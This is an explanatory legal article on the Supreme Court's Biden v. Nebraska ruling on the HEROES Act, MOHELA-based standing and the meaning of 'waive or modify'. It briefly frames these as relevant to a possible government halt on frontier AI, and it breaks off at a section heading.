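# Biden v. Nebraska: how the Supreme Court read the HEROES Act's emergency power, and what that means for a halt on frontier AI

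## The HEROES Act and the 2022 plan to cancel student debt

*Biden v. Nebraska* is a 2023 U.S. Supreme Court decision about how much power an emergency law gives the executive branch. The law, the Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act of 2003 (HEROES Act), lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid during a war or national emergency. In August 2022 the Biden administration cited the COVID-19 pandemic as the emergency and announced that it would use the act to cancel part of the student debt of about 40 million people. Six states sued.

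In June 2023 the Court ruled six to three against the administration, and no borrower received relief under the plan. According to Capozzi (2024), in *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion read "waive or modify" as covering only modest adjustments. It also held that canceling roughly $430 billion in loans needed clear authorization from Congress, and found none in the Act.

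The ruling matters outside education because American law contains many other emergency powers, and officials tend to use them when they want to act quickly and Congress has passed nothing new. This could easily happen with a frontier AI halt, a government order that developers stop training or deploying the most capable AI models. Without a new law, a President would have to base the order on existing statutes.

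An emergency statute is a law that gives the executive extra powers only after the authorities have declared a war, a disaster or a national emergency. Under the HEROES Act, the executive can then set aside or change rules that Congress wrote.

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive must point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims the power to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. Some accounts treat the doctrine as a presumption rather than a rule. The Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the year before *Nebraska*. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Basis for Biden Administration Student Loan Forgiveness* (2022) says that judges following that case are reluctant to find such a power in ambiguous text, especially when the agency has never used the text that way before.

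### Federal student loans and the existing ways out of them

In mid-2022 about 43 million people owed $1.62 trillion in federal student loans, according to *Use of the HEROES Act of 2003 to Cancel the Principal Amounts* (2022), the opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved the plan. The totals had changed little by June 2026, when Federal Student Aid (2026), the office that runs the loan programs, counted 42.6 million recipients and $1.7 trillion. Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965 governs these loans, as well as Pell Grants, which go to students from low-income families.

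Differences between types of student loans determined who could benefit from the plan and, later, who could sue over it. Liu and Stiff (2023), in *Student Loan Cancellation Under the HEROES Act*, explain the two main types. Nearly all new borrowers use the Direct Loan program, in which the Department of Education lends the money itself and pays companies called servicers to bill borrowers and manage their accounts. Under the older Federal Family Education Loan (FFEL) program, which stopped making loans in 2010, private and state lenders lent their own money and the government guaranteed the loans. If a borrower defaulted, a guaranty agency paid the lender and took over the loan, and the Department could later take it over from the agency. At the end of the 2022 fiscal year, borrowers still owed FFEL lenders about $103 billion. A smaller program, Perkins Loans, expired in 2017.

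An FFEL borrower can also "consolidate", which means the Department makes a new Direct Loan, uses it to pay off the old lender in full, and collects from the borrower from then on. The lender gets its principal back early but loses the future interest.

Congress had already provided for canceling some student debt on specific grounds, each with its own conditions. The Congressional Research Service mentions relief for teachers, for people with a total and permanent disability, and for students whose school closed before they could finish. Borrowers in public service can have their remaining balance forgiven after 120 payments, and those on income-driven plans, who pay a share of what they earn, can have theirs forgiven after a set period. Death has ended the obligation to repay certain loans since at least 1986. Title IV also gives the Secretary general authority to compromise or release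 claims, but the administration did not base the 2022 plan on that authority.

### From September 11 to a permanent power

The phrase "waive or modify" is older than the HEROES Act. Congress used it in 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, to let the Secretary relax aid rules for people on active duty. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Amici Curiae Brief of Former Rep. Howard “Buck” McKeon* cites that precedent. The foundation, which litigates for limited government, filed the brief in the Supreme Court to oppose the cancellation plan. It was joined by three former members of Congress, including those who wrote the 2001 and 2003 bills. The brief is advocacy, but it is useful for the record of the debates.

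McKeon introduced the first HEROES Act in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, and a nearly identical bill became law in January 2002. The law covered the emergency the President had declared on September 14 and any later emergency declared "by reason of terrorist attacks". It was due to expire in September 2003. McKeon told the House that reservists leaving their jobs could get relief from loan payments "for a time" and that victims' families could be spared collection calls.

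Representatives Carolyn McCarthy, Tim Roemer and Jerrold Nadler regretted that the bill did not forgive the loans of people whose spouses had died in the attacks. The foundation and its co-signers take these speeches as proof that nobody in Congress thought the Act could cancel debt. The speeches are fair evidence of what members expected in 2001, but they don't prove that, because complaining that a bill does not itself forgive loans is a little different from believing that the Secretary could never do so under it. Representative George Miller, who shared the frustration at the time, filed a brief on the other side in 2023.

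With the first Act about to lapse, Representative John Kline brought a replacement to the House floor on April 1, 2003, less than two weeks after the invasion of Iraq began. The new text dropped the "terrorist attack" qualifier, so it covered any national emergency declared by the President. It also referred to "recipients of student financial assistance" instead of borrowers. Otherwise the two laws were much alike. Kline talked mostly about troops, but he also said the bill would give the Secretary "the authority to address issues not yet foreseen". The House passed it by 421 votes to 1 and the Senate by voice vote.

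This Act too had an expiry date, in 2005. Congress extended it for two years and then, in 2007, made it permanent without changing the power. In the 2007 law, Congress said the Act addressed the situations of "active duty military personnel and other affected individuals". Either side of an argument about the Act's purpose can therefore cite part of that phrase. The members of Congress who spoke had soldiers in mind, but the Act's text covers every national emergency a President declares.

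### What the text provides

The operative part of the HEROES Act is a short section of the U.S. Code, *Waiver authority for response to military contingencies and national emergencies* (20 U.S.C. § 1098bb). Most of the later argument depends on the order of its clauses.

The waiver section of the HEROES Act begins by letting the Secretary of Education act "notwithstanding any other provision of law, unless enacted with specific reference to this section". A waiver therefore overrides any conflicting statute, unless Congress mentioned the section by name when it passed that statute.

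The Act then gives the Secretary power to "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" that applies to the Title IV programs. Both verbs apply to provisions, meaning legal rules, so the Secretary can affect a debt only by waiving or modifying the rules that create or govern it. Words such as "cancel" and "forgive" do not appear. "Discharged" appears once, in a clause about students who leave school and would otherwise have to return part of a grant.

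The Secretary may use the power as he or she "deems necessary" in connection with a war, another military operation or a national emergency, which leaves much to the Secretary's judgment. But the next paragraph of the Act omits the word "deems" and allows waivers only as "may be necessary to ensure" five listed purposes.

The 2022 plan relied mainly on the first purpose, which is to ensure that aid recipients who are "affected individuals" are "not placed in a worse position financially", in relation to their student aid, because of that status. The second is to minimize their paperwork, as far as possible without impairing the integrity of the aid programs, and to help them avoid technical defaults. The other three concern how a family's income is measured, the return of grant overpayments, and relief for schools, lenders and agencies in disaster areas, which is the only relief described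 as "temporary".

A separate section defines an affected individual as someone who meets any one of these conditions:

- serves on active duty during a war, other military operation or national emergency
- performs qualifying National Guard duty during one
- lives or works in a place that a federal, state or local official has declared a disaster area in connection with a national emergency
- has suffered "direct economic hardship as a direct result" of the war, operation or emergency, as the Secretary determines

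A person can meet the third condition without suffering any loss. In an ordinary disaster, the condition covers people in a county or a state, but in a pandemic it can cover everyone, and the Department later read it that way.

The HEROES Act also requires little procedure. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule change and consider public comments before it acts, a process known as notice and comment. The Act exempts the Secretary from this process. The Secretary can instead publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, setting out the terms that will apply in place of the old rules. The Secretary need not decide case by case, but must report on the effects to two committees of Congress within 15 months of first using the power. The section sets no spending limit and does not require Congress to approve a waiver.

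### Seventeen years of modest use, then the payment pause

The Department first used the Act in December 2003, when it issued more than a dozen waivers and modifications. For example, it stopped counting time that a borrower spent as an affected individual toward the usual three-year total limit on postponing Perkins loan payments. It also let schools and guaranty agencies stop trying to collect defaulted loans from people in disaster areas, and it excused students who had to drop out from repaying certain grant money. The Department renewed the package in 2005 and 2007, updated it in 2012, and renewed it again in 2017. In 2012 it also waived a yearly review of eligibility for some repayment plans.

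Liu and Stiff found no earlier use of the HEROES Act as broad as the 2022 plan. The early measures postponed payments or relaxed conditions but left the loan balances in place. Interest kept building up while Perkins borrowers were not paying.

The Department of Education used the HEROES Act on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020. A week later Betsy DeVos, then Secretary of Education, set interest on federally held loans to zero and let every borrower with such a loan pause payments for at least two months. The Department later cited the HEROES Act as her authority. On March 27, Congress ordered much the same relief in section 3513 of the CARES Act, a large pandemic relief law. That section suspended payments, interest and forced collection on most federally held loans until the end of September, and told the Department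 to count each skipped month as a payment toward any loan forgiveness program.

When the CARES Act's suspension ran out, Congress did not renew it, but two administrations kept it going under the HEROES Act. The dates below come from Liu and Stiff and from the Department of Education's *Federal Student Aid Programs* (2022), the notice that later put the cancellation plan into legal form.

| Announced | Administration or body | Pause to last until | Legal basis |
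|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2020 | Trump | at least 60 days | HEROES Act |
| March 27, 2020 | Congress | September 30, 2020 | CARES Act |
| August 8, 2020 | Trump | December 31, 2020 | HEROES Act |
| December 4, 2020 | Trump | January 31, 2021 | HEROES Act |
| January 21, 2021 | Biden | September 30, 2021 | HEROES Act |
| August 6, 2021 | Biden | January 31, 2022 | HEROES Act |
| December 22, 2021 | Biden | May 1, 2022 | HEROES Act |
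| Spring 2022 | Biden | August 31, 2022 | HEROES Act |
| August 24, 2022 | Biden | December 31, 2022 | HEROES Act |

The administration meant the August 2022 extension to be the last. Lawsuits then delayed the cancellation plan, and the administration extended the pause again, until August 29, 2023 at the latest.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that the pause raised the cost of Direct Loans by $77.8 billion between October 2020 and May 2022. By the time the administration announced the cancellation plan, the government had already used the Act to provide nationwide relief, regardless of income, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but had not yet used it to wipe out any borrower's loan balance.

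### The plan of August 2022

On August 24, 2022, Secretary of Education Miguel Cardona announced that payments would resume in January and that the Department would cancel part of what borrowers owed. He justified the cancellation by saying that many borrowers would be at higher risk of falling behind or defaulting once the pause ended, and would then be worse off on their loans than before the pandemic.

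Under the 2022 plan, a borrower could have up to $10,000 canceled, or up to $20,000 if they had ever received a Pell Grant. Income in either 2020 or 2021 had to be below $125,000 for someone filing taxes alone, or below $250,000 for a couple filing jointly or a head of household. Borrowers did not have to show that the pandemic had cost them money. Because the federal government had declared every state, the District of Columbia and five territories disaster areas, the Department of Education treated every person with a Title IV loan as an affected individual.

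The plan covered Direct Loans, Perkins Loans held by the Department, and FFEL loans held by the Department or a guaranty agency, if they were disbursed by June 30, 2022. FFEL loans still held by lenders did not qualify. At first, borrowers could make these loans eligible by consolidating them into a Direct Loan, but the Department ended that option for new applicants on September 29, 2022, the day the six states filed suit.

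The October notice formally "modifies" several existing provisions on discharge, including the section that ended a borrower's debt at death. The Department added a new ground for discharge, based on income, to those Congress had chosen, and stated that it would apply regardless of any other law.

By the Department's count, over 40 million borrowers, about 88% of the total, were eligible for some relief, and 20 million of them would have owed nothing if everyone eligible had taken part. The Congressional Budget Office, which provides Congress with nonpartisan cost estimates, had slightly higher figures, with about 95% of borrowers eligible and about 45% having their balances fully canceled, as Archie (2022) reported for NPR.

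| | Department of Education | Congressional Budget Office |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers eligible | about 88% | about 95% |
| Borrowers left with no balance | about 44% | about 45% |
| Cost to the government | $379 billion | about $400 billion |

Federal budget law defines a loan's cost as the present value of what the government expects to pay out on it minus what it expects to get back. Canceling a balance raises that cost by the principal and interest that borrowers would otherwise have paid. The Department assumed that 81% of eligible borrowers would claim the relief, and different assumptions about take-up are one reason the two estimates differ. The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Suspending Student Loan Payments and Canceling Debt* estimates a cost of $400 billion for the cancellation and another $20 billion for the pause from September to December 2022. The $430 billion in the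 Court's opinion is instead the total of the loan balances that the plan would have erased.

### Two legal opinions, nineteen months apart

The government's lawyers had disagreed about whether the Act allowed mass debt cancellation. On January 12, 2021, in the last days of the Trump administration, Reed Rubinstein, the Education Department's principal deputy general counsel, concluded that the Secretary had no power to cancel loan principal "on a blanket or mass basis". He did not object to the payment pause and called the Department's earlier pandemic waivers appropriate.

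The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that gives legal opinions to the executive branch, reached the opposite conclusion on August 23, 2022, the day before Cardona's announcement. Also on August 23, Lisa Brown, the Education Department's general counsel under Biden, wrote in a memorandum in the Federal Register (2022) that Rubinstein's conclusions were wrong and that his memo should be rescinded. She added that the Department had issued it without following its own procedures for guidance. The denial and the approval both came from political administrations at convenient moments, so neither settles much on its own. Their readings of the two verbs matter more, because the Supreme Court had to choose between much the same readings.

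The emergency ended on April 10, 2023, before the Court ruled, and the pandemic waivers that the Department had updated that June expired on June 30 (Federal Student Aid, 2023). The HEROES Act is still in use. In the Department of Education's *Federal Student Aid Programs* (2024), issued seven months after the decision, the Secretary renewed the older waivers for another five years, mostly for people called to active duty. For example, a student who must leave school because of a deployment still does not have to repay the unearned part of a grant.

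## Who was allowed to sue, and how the plan was stopped before it began

A federal court can strike down an unlawful policy only if someone with standing brings the case. To have standing, Liu and Stiff explain, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own, a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a good chance that a court order would repair the injury.

Most government orders harm someone who can then sue. A developer ordered to stop training an AI model, for example, would lose money and could sue. A program that gives money away is harder to challenge, because the people who receive the money have no reason to object. Taxpayers bear the cost, but the Supreme Court does not let people sue over a harm that each "suffers in some indefinite way in common with people generally". People who get nothing are usually no worse off. Opponents of the 2022 plan therefore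 had to find someone who would lose money if the debt was canceled.

The six states (Nebraska, Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina) offered several theories of standing. Some expected to lose tax revenue. Missouri, Nebraska and Arkansas also argued that the plan would cost them money by encouraging borrowers to consolidate their FFEL loans into Direct Loans, though that argument probably became harder to make once the Department closed the option. Only one plaintiff needs standing for a case to go ahead, and the Court found that Missouri had it, on a theory that no other state could use.

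### Missouri's loan servicer

Missouri created the Higher Education Loan Authority of the State of Missouri (MOHELA) to help students get loans. By 2022 its largest source of revenue was the Department of Education, which paid it to service Direct Loans. MOHELA had 5.2 million federal accounts that June and earned $88.9 million in servicing fees that fiscal year. Missouri's argument had four steps:

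1. Many borrowers owed less than the plan would cancel, so their balances would fall to zero and their accounts would close.
2. The Department pays servicers partly by the number of accounts they handle, so MOHELA would earn nothing more from a closed account.
3. If about half of its accounts closed, MOHELA would lose about half of its fees, or up to $44 million a year.
4. Missouri created and controls MOHELA, so MOHELA's loss is Missouri's loss.

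The $44 million is an upper estimate because it assumes that every eligible borrower would apply, which the Department did not expect. The government also argued that MOHELA would earn new fees for processing the cancellations, and at oral argument Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar agreed with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson that nobody knew what the net loss would be. But a one-off processing fee seems unlikely to make up for years of lost monthly servicing fees, and Liu and Stiff thought the Court could conclude this. Missouri did not need the exact figure, since a smaller financial loss is still an injury.

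According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act* (2023), all nine justices agreed that MOHELA would have had standing if it had sued. They split six to three over the fourth step, because MOHELA was not a party to the case.

### Whether MOHELA's loss was Missouri's loss

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that MOHELA was an instrumentality of Missouri "by law and function". Missouri law gives this some support. Two of MOHELA's seven board members are state officials, and the governor appoints the other five. The governor can also remove any member for cause. MOHELA reports its finances to a state department every year and needs that department's approval to sell some of its loans. It pays no state tax, and the state can dissolve it.

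Roberts relied on a 1953 case, *Arkansas v. Texas*. The University of Arkansas had signed a contract to finance a new hospital, and Texas had sued in its own courts to block the contract. When Arkansas sued in the Supreme Court, Texas objected that any injury belonged to the university. The Court let the case proceed because the university was an official instrument of the state, even though it was a corporation with its own legal powers.

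Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that only MOHELA could properly sue, because of the "separateness, both financial and legal, between MOHELA and Missouri." Missouri is not liable for MOHELA's debts, and its legislature generally cannot spend MOHELA's money. MOHELA can sue in its own name but did not. According to ArentFox Schiff's *SCOTUS Update*, the dissent also pointed out that MOHELA took no part in the decision to sue, did not cooperate in discovery and did not file a brief supporting either side. The Missouri Supreme Court had also described a similar body, which finances health and educational facilities, as separate from the state.

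Roberts has the stronger argument on control and precedent. The power to sue in one's own name can't be decisive if the University of Arkansas also had it. The government denied that the university did, but Liu and Stiff note that the state ruling the government cited was about agricultural schools set up under different statutes.

Kagan has the stronger argument about the money. Arkansas owned all the property the university used, so it stood to gain a hospital if it won its case. Missouri could not spend the fees that MOHELA would keep. The state had a second theory, that a poorer MOHELA might fail to make payments it owed to a state fund, which would have been a loss to Missouri itself. Roberts relied on the direct theory instead.

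MOHELA's absence from the case also supports Kagan. Standing is meant to leave the decision to sue with whoever has the stake, but Missouri's attorney general made that decision for a company that showed no interest in the case. States own many corporations, so an official who dislikes a federal policy could search for a corporation that the policy harms. Still, this objection is about who sued, and the injury itself may have been real. Prelogar told the Court that the government would not contest MOHELA's standing if MOHELA sued over such a loss, so MOHELA could have raised the same legal questions itself.

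### Two borrowers who wanted more relief

The Court unanimously threw out a second challenge on the same day. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that the plaintiffs, represented by the conservative Job Creators Network, were almost alone among the plan's challengers in complaining that it was not generous enough.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Education v. Brown* (2023) describes the two borrowers. Myra Brown would have received nothing because the federal government did not hold her loans. Alexander Taylor earned less than $25,000 a year but had never received a Pell Grant, so the plan offered him $10,000. Someone earning up to five times as much could get $20,000 if they had received a Pell Grant.

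Brown and Taylor said the Department should have let the public comment on the plan and used negotiated rulemaking, in which it bargains with representatives of students, schools, lenders and others before proposing a student-aid rule. The HEROES Act exempts the Secretary from both steps, but the borrowers argued that the exemption covers only measures the Act authorizes, and that the Act did not authorize this plan.

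The borrowers could hardly claim a right to more money under a plan they said was unlawful. They answered that if a court struck the plan down, the Department might cancel debt under the Higher Education Act instead, and they could then use the comment process to argue for a larger share.

Justice Samuel Alito's opinion rejected this argument for standing mainly on traceability, the requirement that the defendant's action caused the injury. The injury to the borrowers, Brown and Taylor, was that they had received no relief under the Higher Education Act. The HEROES Act plan did not cause this, because the Department could use either law, both or neither, so far as each law allowed. The cause was the Department's choice not to offer that relief, and Alito wrote that the usual way to change such a choice is to petition the agency for a new rule.

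Brown and Taylor also relied on a more lenient line of cases about people who lose a procedural right. For example, someone living next to a planned dam site can sue if the government skips an environmental review, even though the review might not have stopped the dam. The dam would clearly harm that person, so the only uncertainty is whether a proper review would have changed the decision. Brown and Taylor, by contrast, could not show that the plan harmed them.

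This reasoning seems sound, though it depends heavily on the borrowers' claim that the whole plan was illegal. In a footnote, Alito wrote that courts can hear a claim from someone unlawfully excluded from an existing benefits program. Taylor might therefore have had a better case if he had accepted the plan and challenged only the Pell Grant condition, though winning would probably have made the plan larger.

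Within hours of the two decisions, the Biden administration announced that it would consider canceling debt under the Higher Education Act, as Brown and Taylor had sought in the case they lost.

### From the first lawsuit to the ruling

The two cases reached the Supreme Court within about ten weeks. The dates come from Liu and Stiff and from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Case | Event |
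|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2022 | *Nebraska* | Six states sue in federal court in Missouri |
| October 10 | *Brown* | Two borrowers sue in federal court in Texas |
| October 20 | *Nebraska* | The trial court dismisses the case for lack of standing |
| October 21 | *Nebraska* | The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Missouri, temporarily blocks the plan |
| November 10 | *Brown* | The Texas court rules the plan unlawful and vacates it |
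| November 14 | *Nebraska* | The Eighth Circuit blocks the plan until the appeal is over |
| November 30 | *Brown* | The Fifth Circuit refuses to suspend the Texas ruling |
| December 1 | *Nebraska* | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| December 12 | *Brown* | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| February 28, 2023 | Both | The justices hear argument |
| June 30, 2023 | Both | The Court rules against the plan in *Nebraska* and dismisses *Brown* |

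The Eighth Circuit issued its order on October 21, before the Department had canceled any debt. The Department had said it might start canceling balances that month, and then told the trial court that it would wait until late October.

In November, the Eighth Circuit blocked the plan without deciding whether it was lawful. The court found that Missouri probably had standing through MOHELA and that the case raised substantial legal questions. It also found that canceling the loans would be irreversible, while borrowers would lose little by waiting because the payment pause was still in force. The pause therefore made the cancellation easier to block. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) describes the order as a nationwide injunction, meaning that it stopped the plan for every borrower.

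The Texas court rejected the borrowers' only claim, which was about procedure, because of the HEROES Act's exemption. But it also held that the Act did not authorize the plan, and it vacated the plan. Vacating an agency's action means setting it aside, normally for everyone and not just the people who sued.

By mid-November, either order alone was enough to stop the plan. The administration asked the Supreme Court to lift both or, failing that, to take the cases before the appeals courts had finished with them. The Court's rules reserve this step, called certiorari before judgment, for cases of "imperative public importance". The justices took both cases and left the plan blocked in the meantime.

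### Nationwide injunctions after *Trump v. CASA*

The Eighth Circuit would have more trouble issuing the same order today. *Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, arose from President Trump's executive order restricting birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held that universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the lawsuit, "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has given to federal courts". Under the ruling, an injunction may go only as far as needed to give "complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue".

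In *Nebraska*, complete relief would have meant protecting MOHELA's fees. A court might have done that by barring the Department from canceling the loans MOHELA serviced while letting it cancel the rest. Missouri would probably have replied that the Department could easily get around such a narrow order, because it decides which servicer gets which accounts.

*CASA* doesn't settle that argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) notes that the justices found the question of complete relief "more complicated" for states and returned it to the lower courts. The Ninth Circuit then upheld a nationwide injunction that Washington and other states had won against the citizenship order.

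The justices also left open whether courts may vacate a policy for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Two of the three claims in the states' 2022 complaint relied on that law, and the Texas court had vacated the plan. If *CASA* had come three years earlier, courts might have used a different type of order, but they could still have stopped the plan.

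The later figures also suggest that *CASA* had a limited effect. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in roughly the first five months of Trump's second term, before the ruling. A year after the ruling, 14 of those injunctions were still in force, and courts had issued nationwide injunctions in 16 more cases, a slower pace but still high by historical standards.

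### How far the MOHELA theory reaches

Missouri kept using the theory. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the State of Missouri (2025) said it had blocked $1.1 trillion of student loan relief under Biden on MOHELA's behalf. The total includes the $430 billion at stake in *Nebraska* and $475 billion in a 2024 Eighth Circuit case. Missouri was describing its own victories, but the figures suggest how useful one loan servicer has been to the state in court.

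MOHELA then tried to use the ruling to claim sovereign immunity, which generally protects states, and any body that is legally an "arm of the State", from being sued without their consent. Jeffrey Good had sued MOHELA and the Department over errors on his credit report, and the Tenth Circuit held, in an opinion by Chief Judge Holmes (2024), that MOHELA was not an arm of Missouri. MOHELA (2025) took the case to the Supreme Court, quoting Roberts's description of it as "an instrumentality of Missouri". A federal court in California had already rejected much the same argument in *Walker v. MOHELA*. The law review article *MOHELA Can Do No Wrong?* explains that court's reasoning that a body can belong to a state for some purposes and not for others.

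The justices took up the immunity question in a case about New Jersey Transit, a state-created corporation that claimed immunity after its buses injured people in New York and Philadelphia. At the January 2026 argument, several justices, including Kagan, suggested that *Nebraska* helped the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Student Loan Ruling Could Decide NJ Transit Dispute* (2026).

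In *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* (2026), all nine Supreme Court justices held that New Jersey Transit was not an arm of the state, mainly because it was a separate corporation that had to pay its own court judgments. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion distinguished *Nebraska* as a case about standing, quoting a footnote from that case that said a body may count as part of the state for some purposes only.

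*Galette* leaves Missouri's standing theory in place but keeps courts from extending it to immunity. The two rulings are in some tension, because Sotomayor wrote that when a state sets up a corporation, courts should presume that it has "all the advantages and disadvantages of separate legal status", which is close to what Kagan had argued about MOHELA. Zinner (2026), in *Why a NJ Transit Lawsuit Before SCOTUS Matters to Student Loan Borrowers*, argues that MOHELA's immunity claims should now fail in every court. His organization is suing MOHELA, so he has an interest in that result, but MOHELA's charter does have the features that counted against New Jersey Transit. If he is right, borrowers can sue MOHELA as they would any other company, even though Missouri can still sue over MOHELA's losses.

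## What "waive" and "modify" allow

After finding that Missouri could sue, the Court had to decide whether "waive or modify" covered the plan. "Waive" and "modify" are the HEROES Act's emergency verbs, meaning the verbs in an emergency statute that define what an official may do. In the 2026 tariff case, the Court interpreted a different emergency verb, "regulate", in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

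Roberts found that the plan was not a modification, a waiver, or a permissible combination of the two, and only then turned to the major questions doctrine. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* (2023), the majority claimed in a footnote that "the statutory text alone precludes the Secretary's program." If that is right, the plan would have been unlawful even if it had cost very little.

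### A 1994 case about telephone prices

Roberts took his definition of "modify" from the Supreme Court's *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. AT&T* (1994). The Communications Act of 1934 required long-distance telephone companies to file price lists, called tariffs, with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and to charge only the listed prices. The section that imposed these requirements also let the FCC "modify any requirement" in it.

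In 1934 AT&T had a virtual monopoly, and the filed prices allowed the FCC and customers to check that it was not overcharging or favoring some customers over others. By the end of the 1970s AT&T had competitors, including MCI, and the FCC came to think that making those competitors file did more harm than good. A small company that charged too much would lose its customers, while filing cost money and made it easier for companies to match each other's prices. The FCC loosened the rule in stages during the 1980s, and by 1992 it let every long-distance company except AT&T choose whether to file. AT&T challenged the policy and won by five votes to three.

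Justice Antonin Scalia began his majority opinion by noting that nearly all dictionaries defined "modify" as making moderate or minor changes. MCI and the government relied on *Webster's Third*, which also listed "to make a basic or important change in". Scalia replied that a word with both meanings would have neither, and would just mean "change". He accepted that someone might say the French Revolution "modified" the status of the French nobility, but only as understatement or sarcasm.

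Scalia also noted that the section contained only one express exception to the power to modify, which barred the FCC from requiring more than 120 days' notice of a price change. He found it hard to believe that Congress would forbid a longer notice period yet let the FCC drop the filing requirement for all companies but one. He added that whether a change is minor depends partly on how important the changed part is to the whole, which is why losing a toenail is minor but losing an arm is not. In his view, filing was central to the scheme, and the FCC had removed it for companies that served 40% of long-distance customers.

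Still, Scalia read "modify" to cover more than trivial edits. He wrote that the FCC could change the form and contents of filings, postpone them, or "perhaps even waive" them altogether in limited circumstances. So a power to modify may have included some power to waive, even though the statute didn't use the word "waive".

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, citing a 1934 *Webster's* dictionary whose first definition of "modify" was "to limit or reduce in extent or degree". Excusing small companies from filing reduces the extent of the filing rule, so on this definition it is a modification, even if a large one. He also noted that the court decree that broke up AT&T was titled "Modification of Final Judgment", a title AT&T suggested.

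### Why the majority said the plan was not a modification

In *Nebraska*, Roberts adopted Scalia's definition of "modify". He wrote that the word has "a connotation of increment or limitation" and means "to change moderately or in minor fashion". The Department's earlier modifications under the HEROES Act fit this definition because they were small and mostly procedural, but the 2022 plan did not. According to the Congressional Research Service, Roberts found that it had "created a novel and fundamentally different loan forgiveness program".

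Roberts also reused the line about the French nobility, writing that the Secretary had "modified" the discharge provisions only in the sense of abolishing them and putting a new regime in their place. This account comes from *'Modify' Means Modify* (2023) by Dechert, a law firm that filed a brief for 43 senators opposing the plan.

Lisa Brown, the Education Department's general counsel, had objected to this use of *MCI* ten months before the ruling, in the department's *Notice of Debt Cancellation Legal Memorandum* (2022). Congress had let the FCC modify requirements "in its discretion and for good cause shown", which gives little idea of how far a modification can go. In her view, the HEROES Act is clearer because a modification must be "necessary to ensure" one of five purposes, so the Secretary could do as much as the purpose required and no more.

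This argument has some force, since *MCI* was about a different statute. But a limit on purposes does not replace a limit on methods. A tenant whose lease allows them to "repaint as necessary to keep the rooms in good order" still can't knock down a damp wall, even if nothing else would work.

A better objection to relying on *MCI* is that the HEROES Act has no equivalent of the 120-day exception, which was one of Scalia's main reasons for thinking Congress meant small changes. Without it, the majority had to rely more heavily on the dictionary definition. But the dictionaries also include Stevens's meaning, to reduce "in extent or degree", which covers cutting a $15,000 debt to $5,000. The Office of Legal Counsel had quoted nearly the same definition from *Black's Law Dictionary*.

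### Why the majority said the plan was not a waiver

Both sides more or less agreed that to waive a rule is to refrain from insisting on it. Roberts described the Department's earlier waivers as "straightforward". For example, the Department had excused students from having to request a leave of absence in writing. A waiver like that removes a specific requirement for the people concerned, and the rest of the rule still works.

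Roberts asked which requirement the Secretary had waived this time. The Secretary could not waive the duty to repay the loan, because the HEROES Act lets him waive provisions, and Roberts found no specific provision of the Higher Education Act that creates that duty. The Secretary therefore had to take what Roberts called a "more circuitous approach". He waived the conditions that limit who can have a loan discharged, and then wrote new ones.

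The Office of Legal Counsel thought it had found provisions of the right kind. It cited these:

- a section of Title IV that requires Perkins loan agreements to provide for repayment of the principal
- a regulation stating that a borrower "is obligated to repay the full amount of a Direct Loan"
- a similar regulation for FFEL loans

The Perkins section can fit Roberts's reading. It sets the terms that schools put in a loan agreement, so the agreement, rather than the section itself, arguably creates the debt. The same section of the U.S. Code requires the agreement to provide that the "liability to repay the loan" ends if the borrower dies, which also treats the liability as something the agreement sets out.

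The regulations are harder to dismiss, because the HEROES Act covers "any statutory or regulatory provision" and a rule that borrowers must repay in full is plainly a regulatory provision. The Office of Legal Counsel suggested that the Secretary could change the regulations to require repayment of only part of a loan, or to apply only to certain borrowers. It reasoned that this would also reduce what borrowers owe under their loan agreements, because the Education Department had advised that those agreements are expressly subject to the Higher Education Act and its regulations.

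But the Secretary did not do this. In the October 2022 notice, the Department of Education listed the provisions it was changing, and all of them concern discharge or cancellation. The list omits the two regulations that state the duty to repay, and the notice gives no reason for this. The notice also calls these modifications "this waiver".

So Roberts had good grounds for writing that "the Secretary does not identify any provision that he is actually waiving". A post on The Volokh Conspiracy that generally praised the majority's reading of the text raised the same doubt. This omission is a good reason to reject the notice the Department published, but a weaker reason to conclude that the Secretary could never waive any part of the duty to repay, because a different notice could have named the regulations.

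### Why combining the two did not help

Liu and Stiff report that Solicitor General Prelogar told the justices at oral argument that the Secretary had waived the eligibility requirements that did not suit the new program, then modified the same provisions to include the limits he had announced.

Roberts agreed that when a waiver leaves a gap in a rule, the Secretary can use the power to modify to fill it. But he thought the replacement must itself be modest, because waiving a provision does not give the Secretary "a free pass to avoid the limits inherent in the power to 'modify'". Otherwise, he wrote, the Secretary could waive provisions "root and branch", fill "the empty space with radically new text", and so rewrite all of Title IV.

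Roberts also thought the plan didn't qualify as a waiver because it added a good deal to the law, whereas a waiver removes something from it. In a passage that Capozzi quotes, he wrote that the plan "not only nullifies existing provisions, but augments and expands them."

### A worked example: the closed-school discharge

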